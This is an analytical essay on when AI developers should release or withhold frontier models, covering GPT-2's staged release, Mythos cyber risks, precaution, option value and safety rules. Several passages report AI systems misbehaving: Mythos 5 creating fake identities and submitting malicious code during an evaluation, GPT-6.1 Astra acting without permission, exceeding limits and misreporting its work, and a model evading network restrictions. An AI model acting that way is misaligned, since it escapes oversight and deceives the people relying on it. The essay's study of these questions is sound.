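Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with a research version of Claude that the public could not use, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to solve for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians elsewhere can read the results that the companies publish, but they can't put their own questions to the same models, and a company's staff will not think of every question worth asking.

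How much is lost depends on how long the delay lasts and whether people can later do what the delay prevented. By late June the US government was holding back GPT-5.6, which became available in July. Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, warned that holding back leading AI tools for several weeks would probably harm American innovation. In *AI #176 Part 2*, thezvi thought the delay was annoying but not very serious, which is probably true of a few weeks' delay for most users. A mathematician who gets a better model in September instead of June can still prove the theorem. A delay does far more harm if the model would have helped doctors choose a treatment, because some patients will die before it arrives.

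## How well consequences have been foreseen, and what to do when they cannot be

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to predict both the harm that withholding it would prevent and the good that would be lost. Judging the decision by its foreseeable results is useful only if people can foresee some of them. There are now seven years of such predictions to check, beginning with those about GPT-2.

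### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists four feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. The company published only a much smaller version of the model. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, so it hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the problem.

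| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | OpenAI's reasoning or findings at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | The full model might produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and text only slightly more credible than the August version's |

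OpenAI's first posts give slightly lower sizes for the three smaller versions. Synced (2019) reported the last release on the day it happened. OpenAI wrote that November that it had kept to its original plan for a staged release, but its February post contains no such plan, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that the company had changed its position in May. OpenAI deserves credit for changing course, but the stages don't show that it foresaw in February how the release would go.

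In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Irene Solaiman, then at OpenAI, and her colleagues reported that they had watched online forums and found people talking about misuse, but no actual misuse. They acknowledged that states and other skilled groups would be the hardest to observe.

OpenAI's partners tested whether the uses it feared were possible. In August, OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. In a later study, readers rated the text's credibility out of 10, giving the full model 6.91, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. The small gap between the full model and the August version made OpenAI more inclined to release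 the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had been right that people could use the model in these ways, but nobody had found anyone doing so.

Detecting the model's text was difficult. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The requirement is so high because people write most of the text that a detector checks. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both the model's posts and people's. It would flag 95 of the model's posts and 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

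Many researchers thought OpenAI should have published the full GPT-2 model. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) distinguished destructive technologies, such as atom bombs, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He thought publicity was the better defence against deceptive technologies, because people who know how easily photographs can be faked are harder to fool, whereas knowing about a bomb protects nobody from it. He also feared that secrecy would slow research and prevent others from checking a laboratory's claims. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang had also called GPT-2's unselected output too incoherent to misuse, but he later corrected the article because he had looked at the wrong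 page of samples.

Other critics thought withholding the model was futile, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Zachary Lipton, in a post that Zeus News reproduces, asked what withholding it could achieve when any of tens of laboratories might do the same work within a month or two. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that copying the model would cost $50,000 to $100,000. He welcomed a couple of months' warning, but argued that a foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that much. Many of the people it targeted couldn't, so withholding the model might mostly deprive them of a means of defense. He was sure that someone would use the model maliciously, but still didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

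The critics were right that others could soon build such a model. But by August nobody had published a full-size one, and several groups that could have done so had also chosen not to. One independent developer trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version and explained in *Addendum* why he would not release it. Lipton concluded that withholding the model achieved nothing, but this did not follow from other people's ability to copy it.

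### What nine quiet months can show

The public did not have the full model during those nine months, so the lack of misuse was mainly evidence about the smaller versions. It does not show that OpenAI's fear was groundless, because the delay itself may have prevented the harm OpenAI feared.

Seeing no misuse is even weaker evidence when monitoring can miss some of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 20% and that its monitoring would have detected such misuse half the time. After detecting none, it should have lowered its estimate to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11%, which might still justify some caution.

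OpenAI also never said how likely it thought the misuse was, so nobody can score its forecast. Someone who gives a harm a 10% chance expects it not to happen, so a year without it hardly tests the estimate. A long series of cases would be a better test. If developers withheld ten models because they thought each had an even chance of doing serious harm, and later released all ten without any, critics would be justified in ignoring an eleventh warning. The probability of that record would be only about 1 in 1,000 if the estimates had been right and the delays had not removed the danger.

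### What people predicted of Mythos, and what followed

The warnings were stronger in April 2026, when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its ability to attack software. Anthropic wrote that the fallout could be "severe" once such abilities spread. *Claude Mythos #2* (thezvi) called every alternative to the limited release vastly worse. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects similar statements, including podcaster Rob Wiblin's view that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals obtained the model.

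People who worked in security were often calmer. Watkins (2026) reports in *Mythos enters the chat* that attackers had already used AI models from 2025 in a large breach of Mexican government bodies. In May, Vicens reported for Reuters in *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated* that several practitioners expected no sudden change. Some defenders already had more flaws than they could fix, and criminals were doing well without AI.

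Forecasts of the models' capabilities were too low. In November 2025 Britain's AISI estimated that their cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The February revision raised the growth expected over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The Five Eyes agencies did better in June, when they warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). GLM-5.3, a general model with strong attacking skills, came out less than three months later.

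Claude Fable 5 was released publicly on 9 June with the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, outside testers had attacked it beforehand. Nothing like the disaster Wiblin predicted happened over the summer, but his forecast was about criminals with the unfiltered model. If the filters work, Fable 5 should do little harm whether or not the underlying model is dangerous, so the lack of a disaster doesn't show that the underlying model is harmless. American export controls also restricted access to Fable 5 for a time.

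GLM-5.3 gives a better idea of what such a model does without safeguards, since anyone could download it and testers easily got past its protections. Early in the autumn Lambert argued that it had reached Mythos's level and that little harm was visible more than a month after its release. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. But defenders had five months to repair software before GLM-5.3 appeared, which an April release would not have given them. Open models may also still lack the important skill of adapting an attack to a new target. In *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, the security company Hacktron reports that frontier models adapted one attack in hours, while the open models it tested never did.

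The attack was one of several incidents that people in the industry called Black October. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, repaired two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server. Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that people had suggested such an attack in 2004 but could not make one work. In 2026 researchers who were trying to get the flaws repaired made it work with the help of AI. Details leaked before the repair was ready. Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers* reports that the head of the network company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions soon afterwards.

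Few of these attempts are known to have succeeded. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, and Britain took 32 government services offline largely as a precaution. Two days later, researchers reported that attackers had taken over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Hacktron says the researchers found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack.

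AI's role was clearer in some of the other incidents. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* describes a criminal who used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. It also cites Google's finding that the number of flaws published each month had doubled during the year. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that successful attacks may not have risen as fast, and defenders publish many flaws because they have repaired them.

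On 30 October Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The events of October partly supported both sides. Defenders had to do a lot of emergency work, but the internet kept running. Nobody had said in April how much damage would count as a disaster, so part of the dispute is about words. Few public accounts identify the model the attackers used, so the incidents are poor evidence about Fable 5's filters.

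Lambert quotes warnings about criminals and hostile states, but a model also did harm that no attacker had asked for. During an AISI evaluation in July, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub. Anthropic itself called the behaviour severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). Neither filtering customers' requests nor keeping the model from the public would have prevented this.

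### Testing a prediction before the harm occurs

Forecasters had to infer from Mythos's test scores what damage it might do in the world, and researchers can measure part of that step directly. Hong and colleagues did so for biology in a randomised trial published in February 2026. AI models had been doing well on written biology tests, and people feared that they could help novices make a dangerous virus. The researchers gave 153 novices either AI models or only the internet and set them laboratory tasks that resembled the steps in producing a virus. Because they assigned the novices at random, a large difference between the groups would probably have been due to the AI.

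In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though chance could explain that. A prediction that AI would let most novices complete the work would have been wrong.

The trial does not rule out a smaller effect. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. AI could therefore have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The result is also limited to novices, and a trained virologist might get more out of the same model.

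The age of the models is a greater limitation. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which were more than six months old when the results came out. Skill at building exploits rose sharply between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Nobody knows whether models' help with laboratory work will improve as suddenly, but a developer can't use this trial to clear a model finished in late 2026. The developer would have to repeat the trial with the new model, which would take months.

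### Deciding without reliable probabilities

No trial can establish whether a future model will take control from people. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faced a similar choice over the release of GPT-5. But Altman had no reliable estimate of the probability, and the release put the world's eight billion people at risk.

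Expected values offer limited guidance on whether to release a model. If a release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be 8,000. Häggström gives this number serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive. Another analyst might estimate the chance at one in a billion and get 8 deaths, and no test could show which estimate was right. Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God has the same difficulty, because a large enough imagined loss can outweigh anything else, however unlikely the loss is.

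People could set a maximum acceptable probability instead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development because AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each release. If 35 releases each carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

Häggström compares AI releases with the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some physicists had wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged this very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know it then, so he thinks the harmless outcome doesn't show that they were entitled to take the risk. He sees a similarity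 in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the company judged the model probably unable to copy itself and gather resources, but said that more research was needed.

Häggström's reference dates the physicists' report to 1946, the year after the test, so the sentence he quotes may not describe what anyone believed on the day. His point about judging people by what they knew still holds, but the comparison is weaker in other ways. Better physics could settle whether the atmosphere would ignite, but the danger from a model depends partly on what its users and rivals will do. A developer can also give its model to a hundred people first, while nobody could have ignited a small part of the atmosphere and then stopped.

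Häggström wants developers to show convincingly before release that the risk is small. He also argues that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a model may meet, so it is hard to see how any developer could satisfy him at present. He accepts this and thinks the leading companies should stop.

### Precaution

According to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version of the principle forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe.

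The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the standard objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, that inaction also carries risk. A principle that rules out every option with a serious risk would forbid both releasing a model and withholding it. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview even from defenders, attackers could still have exploited the flaws the model found. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, add that secrecy can give a few wealthy research groups and countries too much control over AI.

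Defenders of precaution reply by limiting when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options could end unacceptably, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The last condition often fails for AI, since a patient waiting for a treatment cares a great deal about such gains. Gardiner's conditions come closer to fitting publishing model weights that could help start a pandemic than launching a hosted writing assistant.

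The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for AI, recommends restricting access when misuse would endanger public health or safety and is highly probable. Requiring high probability is a serious weakness, because the principle then gives no reason to withhold a model that carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, which most people would want withheld.

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace much of the disagreement about publication to differing beliefs about the risks, about whether restricting access works, and about how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. The best defence of OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 in 2019 rests on the last of these. Even if GPT-2 was harmless, developers may have needed to practise cautious release before they built a dangerous model. The drawback is that people who remember a false alarm may ignore later warnings that are justified.

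### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think more data would not solve the problem of foresight. In a 2000 article on consequentialism, James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Adolf Hitler. Almost any act changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so its foreseeable results are a tiny part of all its results. If the rightness of an act depends on all its results, people seem to have no idea which acts are right.

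A common reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a doctor who would save millions. In a 2016 article, Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for cases like the bandit's, but not for cases where people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and cannot weigh them against each other. She called this complex cluelessness.

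Releasing a frontier model is probably a case of this kind. A release may help the public and governments understand what is coming, but it may also help rivals build dangerous systems sooner. These effects don't cancel out just because nobody can measure them. A small change in the estimated harm from an uninformed public can change whether withholding seems right, so someone who can't narrow that estimate can't settle the question by calculation.

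Consequentialists could consider only the nearer effects, but many of the people most worried about AI are worried about distant ones, such as a few companies gaining lasting power. Consequentialists could also act on a best guess, which always gives an answer, though the answer may soon change. Deontologists have part of the same problem, since anyone who accepts a duty to help others needs to know what would help. Their prohibitions are less affected, because a company can know that it has made a promise without knowing what the world will be like in 2040.

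Cluelessness also gives people a reason to prefer choices they can change as they learn more. A decision then depends less on getting the first estimate right. This doesn't solve the philosophical problem, since keeping options open also has distant effects.

### Reversibility and the value of waiting

Suppose a release has a 0.9 probability of doing 10 units of good and a 0.1 probability of doing 200 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. If the developer can find out whether the model is safe by waiting, and the delay loses 2 units of value either way, it can release the model only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If the developer can instead release now and withdraw access in time to limit the harm to 15 units, releasing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5.

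| Choice | Result if the model is safe (0.9) | Result if it is dangerous (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now, with no way back | 10 | −200 | −11 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 8 | −2 | 7 |
| Release now, withdraw if dangerous | 10 | −15 | 7.5 |

The chance that the model is dangerous is the same in every row. Waiting is worth 18 units more than an irrevocable release only because the developer can act on what it learns. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this kind of value in a 1974 article about developing natural land that nobody could later restore.

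Published weights cannot be recalled, so on these numbers the developer should wait, provided it would find out whether the model is dangerous. If its tests miss a fraction *m* of dangerous models, waiting is worth 7 − 20*m*, which falls to zero when *m* is 0.35. Above that rate, never releasing is the better choice. Tests of open models may well miss many dangerous models, because other people can remove the safeguards after publication. A developer that waits without studying the model and then publishes the weights anyway ends up with −13.

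The loss from waiting also depends on how long the research takes. Solaiman notes that staged releases have no standard timetable and that substantial research on social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. If each month of waiting reduces its value by 2 and the research takes five months, waiting is worth 9 − 10 = −1, and never releasing is again better. Some losses during the delay are irreversible too, such as the deaths of patients the model would have helped.

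A hosted service is closer to the last row, which beats waiting by only half a unit. The advantage disappears if the loss from a dangerous model reaches 20 instead of 15. That could easily happen if the company notices misuse late or hesitates to close a profitable product. A thief could also copy the weights before the company withdraws the model. If the loss is then the full 200, a 2.7% chance of such a theft is enough to raise the expected loss from a dangerous model from 15 to 20.

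Whether the harm from a release can be undone depends on the kind of harm as well as the form of release. A company can prevent most of a spammer's damage by closing the account, but closing an account won't contain a contagious virus that the user has already made. A hosted model that could help someone make such a virus should therefore be treated as an irrevocable release, unless its filters work from the first day. Axios reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters stricter than it expected to need and planned to reduce the number of harmless requests they caught as testing continued. Starting with strict filters makes sense because the company can relax them later, whereas it can't take back a harmful answer the model has already given.

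## Why bind the decision by rules

Launching with strict filters and relaxing them later is a simple rule that a developer can follow without knowing the probability of a disaster. Several developers have gone further and written down in advance which models they will not release, or which safeguards must come first. These commitments can look odd to a consequentialist, because a rule written a year ago doesn't reflect what the developer has since learned about a particular model.

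### Reasons to follow a rule when only results matter

The people who estimate a model's dangers usually hope to release it, because they have spent months on it and customers are waiting. Nobody can prove that their estimate of a small probability is wrong. If the evidence fits any chance of disaster from 0.1% to 5%, a team about to launch may settle on 0.5% in good faith. A team that writes a rule before it knows which model the rule will block has less reason to favour a convenient number.

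Whether the rule does better depends on how bad the estimates are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company builds 20 models that cross a danger threshold. If released, 15 would do 10 units of good each and five would do 60 units of harm each. A rule against releasing any of them yields 0. A committee instead judges each model separately. If it clears all the safe models and a share *q* of the dangerous ones, it yields 150 − 300*q*. The committee beats the rule if it catches more than half of the dangerous models and does worse if it catches fewer than half.

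Other people can also plan around a rule. If a company has promised security teams 60 days with each new model before the public gets it, a hospital can schedule its engineers. Rivals can rely on that promise too, but they couldn't predict what the company would do if it promised only to weigh all the considerations. An inspector can also check whether a company withheld a model that failed a test much more easily than whether it weighed the considerations honestly.

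An early promise can also protect a company from later temptations. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. This worked because the sailors had orders to ignore him if he changed his mind. A company that writes its own safety policy can usually escape its promise by publishing a new version, so the promise holds only if the company would lose something by breaking it, such as staff, customers or money in fines.

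### When the rule seems to do harm

Suppose a rule forbids releasing a model that the developer can see would do only good. The developer adopted the rule to get good results, so following it now seems irrational. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made this objection in 1956 and called such obedience "rule worship."

R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that people think about morality at two levels. At the intuitive level they follow fairly simple principles they have learned. At the critical level they examine the facts, choose which principles to live by and decide what to do when principles conflict. A being with unlimited knowledge and no bias, which Hare called an archangel, could think critically all the time. People are short of time and information, and they are good at persuading themselves that their own case is special, so they do better to keep to their principles under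 pressure and revise them in calmer moments. Hare accepted that breaking a good principle is sometimes right, but he doubted that people in a crisis can tell when.

The example with 20 models shows how strong this answer can be. If *q* is 0.6, the committee clears 15 safe models and three dangerous ones. When it concludes that the rule is blocking a good model, it is right 15 times out of 18, or 83%. Its total is still 150 − 180 = −30, which is worse than obeying the rule, because its few mistakes do so much harm. But if *q* is 0.4, the total is +30 and Smart's objection holds. Hare's answer also doesn't help when somebody really does know better, for instance because a broken test gave a false alarm. The obvious remedy there is to let someone independent rerun the test.

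Brad Hooker defends rules differently in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). His version of rule consequentialism judges a code by the results we could expect if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. In his view, people may accept this theory because it fits and explains our moral convictions better than its rivals do, even if they don't care above all about maximising the good. One such conviction is that a promise binds us even when breaking it would do slightly more good. Someone who accepts rules for that reason can consistently follow one even when breaking it would have better results. Someone who cares only about results cannot use this defence and has to rely on Hare's.

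Critics also suspect that the best rule would have an exception for every case where breaking it does more good, so following it would mean calculating case by case. Hooker replies that people could not learn or trust a code with so many exceptions. He does allow one general exception, for preventing disaster, which a developer could easily abuse. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the need for defences against other AI systems the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, but adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. If a safety rule has an exception for disasters, somebody other than the developer should decide when it applies.

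### Saunders's case against calculating inside a laboratory

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years before resigning, imagines himself as a physicist in the 1940s deciding whether to join the Manhattan Project. He notes that there were plausible consequentialist arguments both for joining and for using the atomic bombs on Japan. He argues that choosing whatever seems to have the best consequences fails when a person's picture of the world is wrong or the people around them have distorted their thinking. He therefore looks for principles that would limit the damage even if the person following them were mistaken, an approach he identifies with rule consequentialism.

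His most specific principle is that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough. At that ratio, the gain would disappear if the harm were a tenth larger than estimated. Benefits ten times as large might be enough, if the company is confident that its estimates are not wrong by a factor of ten.

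Saunders also ranks the evidence a company might offer that a model is safe. A mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks nobody can produce one for AI. Extensive but unsuccessful attempts to bring out dangerous behaviour in testing come somewhere in the middle, and the general impressions of people who have tried the model come last. He ranks a patch that stops one observed fault quite low. If the developers don't understand why the fault occurred, they don't know how many similar ones remain, and he considers this unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible.

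Several of his principles concern races. A company that justifies risky work by saying that a rival would otherwise win should write down the conditions under which it would stop, keep checking how close the rival really is, and at least try to negotiate. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb, and he left once it was clear that it would not. Most of his colleagues had joined for the same reason but stayed.

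Saunders began to form these views when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. The draft defined a "Critical" level of risk but did not address whether OpenAI would release a model that reached it. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Anybody can, so the question makes a rule hard to defend in a meeting. Saunders and others argued for a commitment not to release models at the High or Critical level unless safeguards reduced the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. He reports that many or all of the people who spoke up have since left the company, so an unwritten understanding would have been lost.

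Saunders's principles are much stricter than ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. A release expected to do 100 units of good and 20 of harm would fail a test that requires ten times as much good as harm, and people would lose a net 80 units. He openly fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting, and thinks this is right where failure is unrecoverable. That argument is a good reason for a wide margin when the danger is a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, but a poor one when the 20 units of harm are spam and homework cheating. His principles leave someone inside the company to decide which kind of danger it faces.

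### Capability thresholds

Developers have turned these arguments into policy mainly through capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* distinguishes two ways of using them. Under Meta's 2025 policy, crossing a threshold meant not releasing the model or stopping its development. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, crossing one called for particular safeguards, and the company could then continue. The second approach gives up fewer benefits, but somebody still has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

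Much can depend on that judgement, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model OpenAI later withheld. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could discover unknown flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without human help, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI still released it, which the commitment Saunders had argued for permits if safeguards reduce the risk far enough. The threshold obliged OpenAI to make release depend on the safeguards, but did not settle whether the public would get the model.

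Companies also often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on a dangerous task. If skilled users typically get 10 percentage points more out of a model than the company's testers did, and better tools add another 5 within a year, the company should act when a model scores 35% in testing. Without the margin, it would pass a model that scores 45% in testing and reaches 60% in use.

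Thresholds are also weak because companies mostly apply them to one danger at a time. Small risks add up across dangers as they do across releases, so a company that accepts a 2% chance of disaster from each of five independent dangers has accepted a total chance of about 9.6%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that safety policies often don't address how to combine risks. It contrasts this with aviation, where a government agency sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and every manufacturer has to meet it.

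### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained the best-known promise of this kind, which was to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and it would publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

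Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. This extends the argument about what rivals would do anyway from release to training.

Critics thought Anthropic had weakened its promise just when it was needed. The news site Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. A company far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing, so the pledge mattered most when the race was close, and the new version doesn't cover that case. The new policy also took effect on the day Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most dangerous model so far, though the timing doesn't prove a motive.

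A consequentialist should be willing to revise a rule when its assumptions fail, and Anthropic had hoped that its pledge would lead others to make similar ones. But anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that they might not, so the company could have made its pledge conditional on theirs from the start. People who relied on the pledge also have grounds for complaint, even if revising it leads to good results. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. For some of them, that practice was probably the pledge.

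Amodei now calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if it were false. Saunders's standard would require the company to write down in advance what evidence would make it stop. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model shows that a company can slow down without a fixed pledge, but outsiders still can't predict when Anthropic will do so again.

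### Did GPT-6.1 Astra fail a rule?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it had crossed a capability threshold, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. According to Mint, the newer model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai cites a Wall Street Journal report that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. The model that got around its network restrictions during training on 20 September was a different one, an internal research model.

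GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in one respect, as it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said this quality had to be traded off against staying within authorised limits. A model that has learned to get past obstacles may also get past one that somebody put there on purpose, such as a request for permission.

One test of whether OpenAI applied a rule is whether a large enough improvement in persistence could have made up for the failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model stays within its authorisation in 97% of tasks and finishes 60% of them, while the new one stays within it in 94% and finishes 80%. If the rule is that a model must stay within its authorisation in at least 95% of tasks, the new model fails however many it finishes. A company that weighs these failures against the tasks finished might accept the new model if it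 finishes 80% of tasks but reject it if it finishes 65%.

The known facts fit either a fixed floor or a weighing of benefits against failures. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra despite its greater persistence, as one would expect with a floor, but the failures may have outweighed that gain. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI needed to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like weighing. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" but gave no pass mark. OpenAI most plausibly made a judgement under a general standard. It could show otherwise by publishing what it measured, the score it required, when it set that score and the model's result.

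If it was a judgement, it went against strong commercial pressure. OpenAI had planned the release for October, and its annual developer conference began the next day. This is some evidence against the view that people inside a laboratory will always find a reason to release. But OpenAI was also under pressure to be cautious. A few days earlier it had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Leading AI executives were also about to meet President Trump. The same people might decide differently when under less scrutiny.

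### People who never agreed to the risk

Defenders of rights object to some releases because the developer puts people in grave danger without asking them. They would object even if the developer's estimate of the benefits were unbiased and accurate.

If people had a right against every risk they had not accepted, almost everything would be forbidden, including driving, which puts pedestrians at some small risk. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), considered permitting some risky acts provided that people compensate those they harm. This works badly for the worst dangers of AI, because nobody can compensate the dead and no company could cover the damages from a pandemic.

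Another answer, proposed by Sven Ove Hansson in 2003, is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic roughly qualifies, since most pedestrians also travel by car or bus and voters can change the traffic laws. A frontier model might qualify for someone who uses it and whose government regulates it. The case is weaker for a farmer without internet access, who would be just as exposed to a virus engineered with the model's help but would have no say in the matter and perhaps little of the benefit. Hansson's principle therefore gives developers a reason to be cautious, to spread the benefits widely and to accept public rules.

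Saunders makes a related complaint about Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety. The letter defended an approach based on legal liability, under which companies that doubted the risk of catastrophe could ignore it "at their own peril". Saunders answers that others would be in peril too. In November 2026, Amodei took a position closer to Saunders's, arguing in a passage thezvi quotes that ensuring safety requires regulation as well as liability.

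Consequentialists reply that withholding a model also lacks unanimous consent, since nobody asked the patients who will die before a treatment arrives. Requiring everyone's consent would forbid every option, as the strong precautionary principle does, so they would choose the option with the least danger and the most benefit. They can still value public consultation because it brings in information and makes people more willing to accept the outcome.

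Rights-based theories can also permit actions that risk very large disasters. Some compare people's complaints one at a time and never add them up. In the earlier example of a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person faces only that one-in-a-million risk, about as much as from driving a few hundred miles. Their complaint is much weaker than that of a patient who will certainly die without the model. A consequentialist adds the risks together, gets 8,000 expected deaths, and may also count the loss of all future generations. People who appeal to consent because they fear extinction should check whether their theory lets them count how many would die.

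### Causing harm, allowing it and supplying the means

Whether the patients' deaths count against withholding depends on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. In Philippa Foot's example, a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide is permitted to leave one person elsewhere to drown, but not to run over someone trapped on the road, even though one person dies and five are saved in both cases. If the distinction is sound, a developer that withholds a model is like the driver who cannot reach everyone, and needs much less justification than a developer whose release kills people.

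Consequentialists think the distinction between causing harm and allowing it has no weight of its own, because the victim dies either way. They can still explain why it seems important. Harm that we cause directly is usually more certain than the good we hope to do with it, so a strong reluctance to cause harm is a useful habit, and Hare would have taught it at the intuitive level. On this explanation, the reluctance should count for less when a company has strong evidence that releasing a model would save many lives.

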